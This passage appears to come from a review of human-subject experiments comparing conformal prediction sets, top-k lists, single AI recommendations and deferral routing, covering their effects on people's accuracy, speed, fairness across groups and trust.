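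| GoEmotions | .02 | .4 | 1.0 | .8 |
| Few-NERD | .0008 | .7 | 1.0 | .6 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' mean accuracies divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On GoEmotions, an effect of .4 meant a rise in mean accuracy from 55.4% to 59.1%, or about two more right answers out of 50. On ObjectNet, the conformal sets had a clear benefit over unaided work, but the three-item lists did not (p = .1).

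These p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the sets. Doubling them to allow for a difference in either direction gives .02, .04 and .0016, all below the usual .05 threshold. The GoEmotions result is fairly weak alone, but the three tasks had separate participants, so their results can be combined. If the displays were equally good, combined results this strong would occur only about twice in 100,000 repetitions of the experiments.

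Cresswell and colleagues made two changes to their registered plan. They replaced a collection of Twitter posts with Few-NERD because many of the posts weren't in English. They also used t-tests on pairs of groups instead of the planned analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the three groups differ. Neither change is likely to have produced the result, which also appears on the two tasks they kept.

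Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster. People with conformal sets were fastest on ObjectNet and Few-NERD, and people without help were fastest on GoEmotions. The differences were clear only on Few-NERD, where people with conformal sets were faster than both people without help and people with top-3 lists (an effect of .9 in both cases). A shortlist saves some searching but takes time to read and consider, and these effects may have roughly cancelled out on the other two tasks.

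Participants nearly always chose from the labels the system suggested. With conformal sets, they did so 95% of the time on ObjectNet, 92% on GoEmotions and 99% on Few-NERD. With top-3 lists, the rates were 97%, 94% and 99%. The rates with conformal sets were very close to the coverage stated on the screen, while participants with top-3 lists relied on them slightly more than the stated coverage justified. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people may be better able to judge when to trust a set if its length varies.

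That reading relies heavily on differences of one or two points. On GoEmotions, the 94% for the lists is almost exactly how often they contained the correct label in testing. A longer list is also more likely to contain a person's answer by chance, even if the person ignores the list. And an overall rate doesn't show whether people chose an answer outside the set when the set didn't contain the correct one.

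On GoEmotions, the conformal sets contained the true label about 92% of the time, but people were right only 59% of the time, so they missed a true label that was in the set on about a third of the comments. Only about 8% of answers came from outside the set, which means at least a quarter of all answers were wrong labels picked from a set that contained the right one.

Strict use would not have prevented those errors. If it had corrected every answer from outside the set and changed nothing else, accuracy would have reached only about 67%, the same as the classifier alone.

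### Larger sets and a weaker classifier

Cresswell and colleagues then recruited 150 more people for two follow-up tests that were not in the registered plan. In the first, 50 people did the GoEmotions task with the same classifier and target coverage, but a less well-tuned conformal method that produced larger sets.

| GoEmotions display | Mean number of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original conformal sets | 2.49 | 59.1% |
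| Larger conformal sets | 2.77 | 56.9% |
| Top-3 lists | 3 | 55.4% |

Accuracy fell as the displays grew longer. However, the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of conformal set has a standard error of about 1.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

At any given set size, people were about as accurate in both versions. Overall accuracy fell because the larger version gave them fewer singletons, where their accuracy was highest, and more long sets, where it was lowest.

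Accuracy stayed level within each set size but fell overall, as one would expect if the extra labels themselves caused mistakes. If people had ignored the sets, overall accuracy would have stayed the same and average accuracy within each size would have risen. Singletons go to the easy cases, so the comments that lost their singleton would be harder than most singleton cases and easier than most of the others, and moving them would raise the average in both categories. With only 50 people in each group, the evidence that the extra labels caused mistakes is weak.

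The second follow-up used the ObjectNet photographs again, but with a smaller version of CLIP, whose top label was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the larger version. One new group of 50 saw the smaller model's top-3 lists and another saw its conformal sets. The lists now omitted the true label for 19.5% of calibration photographs, so α rose to .195.

The conformal sets had a smaller benefit with the weaker classifier. Switching to the stronger one made people with conformal sets much more accurate but helped people with top-3 lists less, although coverage rose by a similar amount in both groups. People in both groups still chose from the suggested labels at close to the rate of coverage. The size of the conformal sets changed, however, because a better classifier produces more sets with a single label, whereas a top-3 list has three labels even when the classifier is nearly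 certain of one.

### How much comes from singletons

Both follow-ups and a breakdown of the main trial by set size suggest that much of the gain comes from singletons, the sets with one label. In the main trial, conformal sets had their largest advantage over the other two conditions when they were singletons, and also saved the most time in those cases. For Photo A from the running example, the conformal set shows "dog", while a top-3 list shows "dog, wolf, coyote". The two extra labels add two ways to go wrong and almost no chance of supplying a correct answer that the set missed.

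The result in the trial's title could therefore come mostly from not cluttering easy cases with extra options. Cresswell and colleagues also credit the sets with showing people how uncertain the classifier is, but it is less clear how much that adds. People may already know which cases are hard and slow down without a long set to prompt them. Participants without any help were less accurate on the cases that received large conformal sets, and all three groups took longer over them.

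Cases where a conformal set contains exactly three labels would help to isolate the effect of showing uncertainty through set size, because a top-3 list shows the same three labels. The only difference is that people in the conformal group have seen shorter sets and can tell that this one is long. If they did better than the top-3 group on these cases, the improvement would have to come from what they inferred from the length or from habits they had formed on other cases. A similar test for single-label sets needs a group that sees only the top label every time, so that the same label appears with and without the information that the classifier's confidence is high.

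The trial gave participants a good chance to learn how far to trust sets of each length, because they found out the right answer after each of 70 or 120 cases, including practice. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out. If a set's length adds little when feedback follows every case, it probably adds less where feedback is slow.

A little evidence suggests that people like short sets as well as doing better with them. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) tests sets that can replace several specific labels with a broader category. The researchers compared these with ordinary sets on 500 random cases from two collections. On images, they preferred ordinary sets when these were small, and the broader categories when they were unsure or the labels were very fine-grained. The study was preliminary, covered only the researchers' own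 preferences, and didn't measure accuracy.

### No group saw a single recommendation

The biggest omission in the main trial is that no participants saw the classifier's top label alone. On two of the three tasks, that label was right more often than the participants who had help. On GoEmotions, it was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people given conformal sets, so a designer who cared only about accuracy would have done eight points better by using the classifier alone. On Few-NERD, the classifier was right 91.1% of the time and also beat every group of participants.

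Only ObjectNet showed complementarity. Unaided participants were more accurate than the classifier, which scored 83.3%, and participants with conformal sets were more accurate still. People and the classifier had different weaknesses. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 20 classes was 13.4 percentage points for the classifier and 7.8 for unaided people. On backpacks and candles, for example, people using the classifier's suggestions were sometimes more accurate than either people or the classifier alone. On bandages, batteries and blankets, which the classifier recognised poorly, its suggestions tended to make people less accurate.

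The results may differ between tasks because of how the classifiers were trained. An answer on GoEmotions counts as correct if it matches the label chosen by the people who originally labelled the comments, and the classifier had trained on a large number of those labels. Participants had seen only 20 practice examples and a labelled example of each sentiment. The Few-NERD classifier had the same kind of advantage, but CLIP had none on ObjectNet. The two losses might therefore reflect how well people could guess a dataset's conventions more than how well they could judge sentiment or names. A professional who knows the conventions of the job might do better.

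The sets also didn't show which label the classifier scored highest, so on GoEmotions, participants willing to follow the classifier could do so only when the set contained only one label. With a single recommendation, they could have scored 67.2% by agreeing every time, though people might not agree often enough to reach that accuracy. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) included a group with single recommendations but didn't match the coverage of its displays.

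Given the follow-up with the weaker classifier, the missing single-recommendation group matters more as classifiers improve. A stronger classifier produces more conformal sets with only one label, and these show the same label as a single recommendation. Sets can then beat top-3 lists more easily, since the lists still include two extra labels, but beating them provides less evidence about whether a designer needs sets at all.

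### Unequal benefits between groups

The averages in the first trial hid large differences between classes of object, and such differences matter more when people are being classified. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran a second preregistered experiment to test whether prediction sets help participants classify people from some groups more than people from others.

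Six hundred new participants took part, and they could again choose any label. In the first task, they saw a photograph of a person for one second and named the person's occupation. The people pictured were grouped by age as younger, middle, older or unknown. In the second task, participants named the occupation described in a short biography of a man or woman. In the third, they listened to a male or female actor and named the emotion. The classifiers for the three tasks were built on CLIP, the 2018 language model BERT and the 2020 speech model wav2vec 2.0, respectively.

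Each task had four groups of 50 participants. One had no help, and the other three saw sets with a target coverage of 90%:

- Average-k sets, the method that Lorieul and colleagues studied, with the average length chosen to reach 90% coverage.
- Ordinary conformal sets, with one threshold for everyone.
- Group-calibrated conformal sets, with a separate threshold for each age group or gender.

The last method is the obvious remedy for the problem Angelopoulos and Bates described, where coverage is 90% overall but much lower for a minority. Many researchers had treated equal coverage as the standard of fairness. But if the classifier is worse at recognising older people's occupations, the only way to raise their coverage is to put more labels in their sets, while the sets for the group that is easier to classify get shorter.

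Cresswell and colleagues measured the benefit of each display by estimating how much it multiplied the odds of a right answer compared with no help, after adjusting for the difficulty of each case. For someone who would be right 60% of the time unaided, an odds ratio of 1.37 means a rise to about 67%, and a ratio of 0.91 means a fall to about 58%. They then divided the highest odds ratio among the groups by the lowest. A result of 1 means the display helped equally with every group.

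| Task | Sets | Largest coverage gap (points) | Largest gap in mean set size (labels) | Inequality of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Ordinary conformal | 11.4 | .75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Group-calibrated | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | .01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Ordinary conformal | 2.7 | .03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Group-calibrated | 0.0 | .43 | 1.33 |
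| Recordings | Average-k | 2.8 | .12 | 1.02 |
| Recordings | Ordinary conformal | 3.9 | .07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Group-calibrated | 0.6 | .71 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage across groups made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. With the photographs, group-calibrated sets gave an odds ratio of 1.37 for younger people but 0.91 for older people and for those of unknown age. On the recordings, ordinary sets helped about equally with both genders, but group-calibrated sets gave odds ratios of 1.43 for women and 1.12 for men.

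The evidence for actual harm to older people is weak. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed older people, so a typical participant saw about three, and neither of the .91 figures differs significantly from 1. The inequality measure also compares the best group with the worst, which pushes it above 1 even when the true benefits are equal, especially with four groups. The conclusion has some support because ordinary sets were fairer than group-calibrated ones on every task, as Cresswell and colleagues had predicted, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if the two methods were equally fair.

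They found that the gaps in benefit tracked the gaps in set size and in how often each group received singletons. Differences in coverage, or in how often participants chose from the set, explained little. This fits the first trial, but average set size can't fully explain the gaps in benefit. For the biographies, the average-k sets were almost exactly the same length for men and women, but the benefits were as unequal as those of the group-calibrated sets. For the photographs, average-k had a larger gap in set size than ordinary conformal sets but a smaller gap in benefit.

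The experiment also roughly tests whether people gain anything from the conformal guarantee itself, because average-k sets vary in length but have no such guarantee. On the recordings, the odds ratios were nearly the same, at 1.30 and 1.32 for average-k and 1.34 and 1.36 for ordinary conformal sets. On the biographies, average-k did better for women (1.91 against 1.46) and worse for men (1.42 against 1.63). Neither method was consistently better, so it looks as though any sensible method of varying the length would do. The guarantee may still be useful for other reasons, such as when a hospital must promise a maximum error rate.

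### Language models in place of participants

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either experiment with new human participants. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, comes closest. It gave language models the same three tasks as the second experiment, with newly built prediction sets, and recorded their answers. Collecting 60,000 answers this way can cost as little as $1, compared with about £1,500 in payments for each human experiment. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Qwen2.5.

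The models' results were in the same order as the human results but differed in size. The figures below give the inequality of benefit as a percentage above 1.

| Task | People, ordinary sets | People, group-calibrated | Models, ordinary sets | Models, group-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Recordings | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

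On the biographies, the two methods gave the models such similar results that the models' agreement with people means little. Liu and colleagues present testing with models as a cheap first check that can guide later studies with people. Their study had no top-3 lists either, so it doesn't bear on the result of the first trial.

Liu and colleagues used their simulated participants to compare five conformal methods on the same three tasks and a fourth, predicting people's income bracket. On every task, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. They recommend calibrating separately for clusters of labels with similar difficulty instead of for groups of people.

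Their results also show that equal set size has a weakness as a goal, since a designer can achieve it by adding useless labels to the easier group's sets. One of the five methods limits the length of each set directly and accepts a looser guarantee. Its benefits were the most equal on the photographs and biographies, but its sets were longer than the other methods' sets, averaging 3.50 labels on the photographs against 2.62 for ordinary conformal sets. It also improved the models' accuracy less on every task.

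## Experiments comparing prediction sets with one suggestion and with ten

Many systems already show people the classifier's top label, but the trials by Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw only that label. Two other experiments, one with 30 participants and the other with 600, included such a group.

### A tie on eighteen images

Babbar and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific and divided them into two groups of 15. Both groups said what they thought each of the same 18 pictures showed. The pictures came from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One group saw the classifier's top label next to each picture, and the other saw a conformal set built with RAPS and a target coverage of 90%. After each picture, participants rated the usefulness of the classifier's output and their confidence in their own answer, and at the end they rated their trust in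 the model.

| | Top label | Conformal set | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .76 | .76 | .999 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 5.43 | 6.94 | .003 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.21 | 7.88 | .082 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 5.87 | 8.00 | < .001 |

People liked the sets much more but were no more accurate with them. On the third of the pictures that the classifier was least certain about, people with sets rated the output more useful (7.28 against 5.30), but their accuracy was .66 against .64. On the easiest third, they were more confident in their answers (8.82 against 7.88), but their accuracy was .87 against .90. Neither difference in accuracy was significant.

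The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that sets improve the performance of human-AI teams compared with the top label alone. If performance means accuracy, this experiment doesn't support that. The paper's summary of the experiment reports no significant difference in accuracy, but higher ratings of usefulness and trust for sets. A second experiment in the paper, which combined sets with deferral, had no group that saw only the top label.

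The tie is also weak evidence that the two displays are equally good. Based on the reported margins of error, the true difference could be about seven points in either direction. With 15 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a difference of roughly ten points or more.

The choice of pictures matters at least as much as the number of people. Babbar and colleagues picked six pictures from each of three levels of difficulty. In each group of six, the top label was right for four pictures and wrong for two, but the set contained the right label for all six. The top label was therefore right for 12 of the 18 pictures, close to the classifier's usual accuracy of about 65%. The sets contained the right label for all 18, whereas sets with 90% coverage would normally omit it for about two.

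This selection favoured the sets, since no participant saw one that left out the right answer. That makes the lack of any gain in accuracy more discouraging. It may also explain the higher trust in sets, because participants may have been rating how often each display was right, and the top label was wrong a third of the time while the sets always included the answer. People with sets also read that the classifier was 90% sure that the answer was among the labels listed, while people with the top label saw no such figure.

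Both groups were more accurate than the classifier, which was right on 67% of these pictures. It is unclear whether they were also more accurate than people working alone, because the experiment had no unaided group. In a separate check, 20 people averaged 69% on 15 randomly chosen pictures from the same collection, but those pictures were different from the ones in the experiment.

### Four displays and a thousand labels

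*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, by Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and two colleagues, describes a much larger preregistered experiment, published in 2024. Its 600 participants, also from Prolific, labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes as specific as "minivan" and "computer mouse". The researchers assigned 150 people to each of four displays:

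- **No help:** the photograph alone.
- **Top-1:** the classifier's top label, with its softmax score.
- **Top-10:** the ten highest-scoring labels in order, each with its score.
- **Conformal set:** a RAPS set with a target coverage of 95%, in order of the classifier's confidence but without scores.

Participants could choose any of the 1,000 labels, so this was lenient use. They could type a label, search by keyword or browse a tree of categories, and they could open an example picture for any unfamiliar label. They earned $4 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct answer. Labelling 16 photographs took about 20 minutes on average. It took slightly longer with ten labels or a prediction set than with one label or none.

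The classifier was a wide residual network, a 2016 design, with an accuracy of about 82% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. To test out-of-distribution cases, the researchers tried 15 ways of corrupting the photographs and kept the five that most reduced the classifier's performance: snow, frost and three kinds of blur, all at maximum strength. Each participant saw 4 ordinary photographs and 12 corrupted ones, drawn from a pool of 80.

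Zhang and colleagues balanced this pool by difficulty and by the size of the conformal set. They called a photograph easy if the classifier gave its true label a probability of at least about .49, and hard otherwise. They then divided each difficulty level into photographs with smaller sets and photographs with larger ones. The table shows what each display contained for the resulting eight groups of ten photographs.

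| Photographs | Mean set size | Top label right | Top ten include the truth | Set includes the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy, smaller sets | 2.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary, easy, larger sets | 19.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Ordinary, hard, larger sets | 51.5 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Corrupted, easy, smaller sets | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
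| Corrupted, easy, larger sets | 28.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 10% | 20% | 90% |

"Easy" therefore means easy for the classifier, which in practice means that its top label was right. Nobody could sort new photographs this way, because doing so requires the true label.

The sets were far longer than in the experiments described earlier. Going by the sizes in the table, a typical participant in that group saw sets averaging 34 labels. On photographs like these, a person with a conformal set has to read through a long list, with the classifier's top-ranked labels first.

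### Small differences overall

All three displays helped a great deal, and they differed little from one another.

| | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | .53 | .38 | .41 |
| Top-1 | .74 | .59 | .63 |
| Top-10 | .76 | .59 | .64 |
| Conformal set | .73 | .63 | .66 |
| Classifier alone | .725 | .525 | .575 |

The last row is a calculated average of the top label's accuracy in the eight groups, weighted by how often participants saw each group.

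By that calculation, all three displays achieved complementarity across the 16 photographs. The gain over the classifier came almost entirely from the corrupted photographs. On the ordinary photographs, people shown a single label or a prediction set did about as well as the classifier alone, and people shown ten labels did slightly better.

The classifier also looks weaker here than it would in normal use, because the researchers selected photographs so that half were hard. Only about 24% of the 25,000 ordinary photographs they drew from would count as hard. Of those 25,000, 56% received a set with one label, so in normal use the top-1 and conformal displays would usually look identical apart from the score. The experiment is most informative about the minority of cases where the displays look very different.

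### The ranking reverses with the classifier's errors

The similar averages hide large differences that point in opposite directions. On corrupted photographs, people were right at the following rates.

| Corrupted photographs | No help | Top-1 | Top-10 | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 38% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, smaller sets | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, larger sets | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

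The 38% is derived from the unaided group's overall accuracy. The other figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, typically with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

On the easy photographs, every display contained the right answer, and people tended to do better when they saw fewer alternatives. They did about ten points better with the single label than with the sets. But they also did better with the ten-item list than with the sets, even though the sets for half of these photographs averaged only five labels, so length alone can't explain the result. The reason may be that the list showed scores and the sets didn't, because someone who sees a high score next to the first of ten labels has a good reason to stop reading.

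The order reverses on the ten hard photographs with smaller sets. The top label was wrong for all ten, and participants who saw it did worse than unaided participants. The sets contained the right label for nine of the ten, and participants who saw them were nearly twice as accurate as unaided participants, even though the sets averaged 30 labels.

The results for the hard photographs with larger sets show the limit of that benefit. Unaided people recognised more than half of these photographs, and a set with about 91 labels did not change their accuracy. The single label lowered their accuracy by 11 points. The ten-item list lowered it by 22 points because all ten labels were wrong for eight of the ten photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing nothing might be better in such cases.

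Unaided accuracy averaged about 38% over the two hard groups, the same as for the easy photographs, so people working alone found the photographs that the classifier got right just as difficult as the ones it got wrong. Their sense of difficulty was therefore a poor guide to when the classifier was wrong, which may be why so many followed its wrong suggestions.

Whether sets or the single label work better depends on how many cases are hard. Sets trailed the single label by 10 points on easy corrupted photographs and led it by 19 points on hard ones. At those rates, sets do better when more than about a third of the corrupted photographs are hard. The researchers fixed the share at one half, so the three-point overall lead for sets is partly due to that choice. With the five corruptions they used, the classifier is wrong on 57% of photographs, which would favour sets even more. Milder corruption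 would leave more easy photographs and could put the single label ahead.

Results for ordinary photographs showed some of the same pattern. On hard photographs with smaller sets, accuracy was 55.6% when people saw only the top label, 64.5% when they saw ten labels and 74.2% when they saw prediction sets. These sets averaged eight labels and contained the correct label slightly less often than the ten-label lists. People still seemed to do better with the sets, although the margins of error for the two overlap. This fits the matched-coverage trial, where people also did better with shorter lists. On hard photographs with larger sets, which averaged 51.5 labels, accuracy with sets was only 52.8%.

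These comparisons use only ten photographs per group, or twenty for the easy corrupted ones. The statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between photographs, so its margins of error are too narrow for generalising to new images. The choice of photographs matters a lot. Unaided participants were right on 24% of one group of hard corrupted photographs and 52% of the other, and the classifier needed longer sets for the second group.

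### Wrong answers that come closer

Mistaking one breed of dog for another lowers accuracy as much as mistaking a dog for a bus. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how far each answer was from the correct label, by counting the steps between them in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories.

This measure mostly ranked the displays as accuracy did. On hard ordinary photographs with smaller sets, people shown the top label were right about as often as people without help, but their answers averaged 1.8 steps from the truth instead of 2.4. A wrong suggestion can still point to the right kind of object. On hard corrupted photographs with smaller sets, wrong suggestions seem to have led people further from the truth. Answers averaged 6.2 steps away with the top label, 5.7 without help and 4.2 with sets.

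With the larger sets, the average distance fell to 3.4 steps, although people were right only slightly more often. The researchers suggest that people may pick up clues from a long list even when they don't find the right label on it. But unaided answers to those photographs were about as close to the right label, so the clues can't have helped much.

### Other differences between the displays

The three displays differ in more than the number of labels. The most serious difference is that people saw scores with one label and with ten, but not with sets. Among the 35 people with ten-item lists who said they trusted the AI, about 54% put more trust in labels with high scores. In theory, scores add useful information if they are accurate, and corrupting a photograph makes them less accurate. Leaving out the scores could therefore have put sets at a disadvantage on easy photographs and at an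 advantage on hard ones, which is the pattern the researchers found. Testing sets with scores, or ten labels without them, would have shown how much of the reversal came from the scores.

The second difference is coverage, which the researchers didn't match. On corrupted photographs, the sets contained the true label 95% of the time and the ten-item lists 70% of the time. The sets were also several times longer on hard photographs. A fixed list of 60 labels might have helped people just as much on those photographs, but it would have been far too long for the easy ones. The advantage over ten labels therefore shows that seeing more candidates can be useful when the classifier is uncertain, but not that the conformal method itself makes the difference.

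About 60% of participants shown a single suggestion said they looked for a better match in the tree of categories, compared with 23% to 28% of those shown longer displays. The researchers also counted the participants who chose only suggested labels for all their answers.

| Display | Never left it on ordinary photographs | Never left it on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 39% | 3% |
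| Top-10 | 95% | 25% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 48% |

Part of the drop is automatic, since there were 12 corrupted photographs and only 4 ordinary ones. But people also seem more likely to stick to the list when it is longer. This is harmless if the list contains the correct label. Otherwise, people who start from the list are in the situation that Donahue and colleagues modelled as anchoring, and the results with ten labels on the hardest corrupted photographs show how much harm that can do. People given a single label searched more, but not enough to make up for its errors.

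### Evidence about unfamiliar cases

The results on corrupted photographs are the best experimental evidence so far on how prediction sets work with cases unlike those used for calibration. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to such cases, but the sets still did very well, partly because of which photographs the researchers happened to use.

| Corrupted photographs | Top label right | Top ten include the truth | Set includes the truth |
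|---|---|---|---|
| All, averaged over the five corruptions | 43% | 70% | 80% |
| The 40 in the experiment | 52.5% | 70% | 95% |

The first row shows that sets degraded more slowly than the other displays, because they grow when the classifier is less confident. But their coverage still fell from 96% on ordinary photographs to 80%, well below the promised 95%, and was only 72% with glass blur.

The second row shows that participants never faced this problem. In the 40 photographs they saw, the sets had the target coverage, and their lead over the ten-item lists grew from 10 points to 25. With typical corrupted photographs, about one set in five would have left out the right label. The sets' advantage over the ten-item lists would probably have been smaller, and people who never looked beyond the set would have made more mistakes.

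Jessica Hullman wrote in a 2024 blog post that the team would ideally have tested cases where the stated coverage was false. For the images they generated, reducing the sets' coverage as much as the top label's accuracy would have taken a lot of cherry-picking. Hullman therefore expects the results to apply mainly where sets degrade gracefully, and doubts that designers can usually know this in advance. A classifier can be wrong with high confidence on a new kind of case. Its sets then stay short and omit the correct label, much like the single label that did so badly on the hard photographs.

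On the photographs in the experiment, the corruption lowered people's unaided accuracy from 53% to 38% and the classifier's accuracy from about 73% to 53%. Other changes can affect only the classifier. For example, a hospital might buy a scanner with slightly different contrast, which makes the software less accurate while radiologists read the images as well as before. Following the display could then reduce people's accuracy more, and a long list would help them less. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing such changes in future experiments, along with deliberate attacks on the classifier.

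The researchers used 25,000 labelled photographs to calibrate the threshold for the sets. They point out that a designer could use such data to train a better classifier instead, and that the modest advantages of sets in this experiment might not outweigh that improvement.

### What people would pay

Before they left, participants imagined doing 16 more photographs of the same kind and said how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to keep their display. The researchers compared these amounts with how much more each group had earned in bonuses than the group without help.

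| Display | Would pay | Extra bonus earned | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | $1.70 | $0.86 | $0.84 |
| Top-10 | $1.84 | $0.88 | $0.96 |
| Conformal set | $1.78 | $0.98 | $0.80 |

Participants in all three groups valued their display at roughly twice what it had earned them. Prediction sets earned participants the most, but people offered slightly less for them than for ten-item lists. The differences between the offers are well within the margin of error, and nobody had to pay. Participants also didn't know how they would have done without the display, so they had little to base a price on.

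Together with the ratings in the smaller experiment, these answers suggest that people are poor judges of which display helps them. Babbar and colleagues found large differences in perceived usefulness but none in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on some kinds of photograph differed by up to 28 points between displays, while the prices people would pay barely differed. The two experiments also had different results on whether people prefer sets, probably because the sets differed in length. Sets in the smaller experiment always contained the correct label, and examples include "orange, pear" and a list of six labels. A grid with dozens of labels is less attractive even when it helps more, so a designer who relies on a satisfaction survey could easily choose the wrong display.

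### Experiments since 2024

In March 2025, Hullman and colleagues still described the value of conformal sets for human decisions as elusive. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given one group a single recommendation and another a prediction set on the same task, but two studies from 2026 are similar enough to be useful.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested top-2 lists from GPT-5-mini, a much more capable system than the image classifiers. The tasks included science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. The researchers used lists only for the 191 questions on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. Accuracy on the 122 questions kept for testing was as follows:

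| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 37.7% |
| People with two answers | 38.3% |

The lead over the model is 0.6 percentage points, which is less than one question out of 122. Compared with working unaided, the list raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when the model's answer was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

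A list should beat a single recommendation in the second group, the only one where the second answer can help the person. The smaller gain still made up about a third of the total improvement because the model was wrong on most of these questions. But Xu and colleagues had no participants who saw only the model's first answer, and such participants might have gained as much by agreeing with it. Persuasive explanations for wrong answers could also cancel the benefit of seeing an alternative.

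In the other recent study, Giacchetta and colleagues tested conformal sets on noisy photographs and single recommendations on a separate task, telling fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. The email task has only two possible answers, so a single label is the natural display. In a replay of earlier answers, people were right on about 79% of emails without help and 76% when they always saw the classifier's label. When a learned policy could show the label for at most 30% of emails, accuracy rose to about 81%. With 200 test emails, differences this small could be due to chance, but they fit the finding that a single label can do harm when it appears on the wrong cases.

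The same study tested a simpler rule, which showed the label first for the emails that a classifier was least certain about. This rule never did better than showing no labels. Uncertainty identifies the difficult cases, but help doesn't necessarily work best on those. People likewise gained nothing from seeing the classifier's candidates for the photographs with 91-label sets, which were the ones it was most uncertain about.

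In a new experiment with the emails, participants also followed the label more often when they had asked for it (96% of the time) than when the system decided to show it (85%). Among the people for whom the system decided, accuracy was 82%, and it would have been 85% if they had always accepted the label they saw (p = .004). In the matching experiment with photographs, people chose a label from the set about equally often whether they had asked for the set (93%) or not (91%). Unrequested advice might be easier to accept as a set because the person still has something to decide, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to test that explanation.

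## Routing cases between AI and person, with and without prediction sets

A router reduces the number of cases the person has to decide, whereas advice under lenient use leaves every case to the person. Charusaie and colleagues describe the aim of learning to defer as reducing both error and human effort.

Routing can also protect people from bad suggestions if the AI's guess stays hidden in the cases passed to them. On the hardest corrupted photographs in the ImageNet experiment, people who saw ten labels did much worse than people who saw none, because the list usually left out the correct label.

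The drawback of deferral is that each case is decided using only what the AI knows or only what the person knows. When the AI answers, nobody consults the person who has the medical records or heard the animal howl, and nobody can catch the AI's mistakes. When the person answers, the classifier's output goes unused. A set of two labels could therefore beat deferral on photo B.

### How much work is left for the person

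The three running photos show how the forms of advice differ in workload. The sets below use α = .2.

| | Photos the person handles | Labels to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | B and C | 4 + 4 |
| Strict sets, singletons accepted automatically | B and C | 2 + 3 |
| Lenient sets | A, B and C | 1 + 2 + 3, or any other label |

Strict sets can therefore spare people as many cases as a router does, and also shorten the remaining cases, if nobody has to confirm the singletons.

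With sets, the share of cases left to the person depends on the error rate, whereas a router's designer can set that share directly. In Giacchetta and colleagues' replay of noisy photographs, accepting singletons automatically would have left people with 33% of the photographs at α = .05 and 45% at α = .01. Under lenient use, sets can save time only if people answer faster, and in Cresswell and colleagues' trials, conformal sets clearly saved time on only one of three tasks.

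Routing saves the most when nearly all cases are easy. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studies routing on photographs from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of the pictures are empty, and conservationists want to discard those before anyone identifies species. A group of AI models gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal, and the router passes the picture to a person if the score falls between two thresholds. Bondi and colleagues chose thresholds that send about 1% of pictures to a person.

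They estimate that this would cut a month's checking from 302 hours to about 3. The 302 hours seem to allow ten seconds for each of 109,000 pictures, although in the same estimate they allow only one second for an easy one. At that rate for the easy pictures, the whole job would take about 33 hours, so routing would save roughly 90% of the work instead of 99%.

### What to tell people about a deferred case

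Designers usually estimate a router's accuracy from answers that people gave while working alone, which assumes that people answer the same way when they know an AI has passed them the case. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people from Prolific, who judged whether 80 camera-trap pictures contained an animal. The router had deferred all 80 pictures. Each picture appeared next to one of four messages, and each participant saw 20 pictures with each message.

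| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures are derived from averages in the paper. Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by three points on average. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the deferral to mean the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, and they recommend recording response times to test this.

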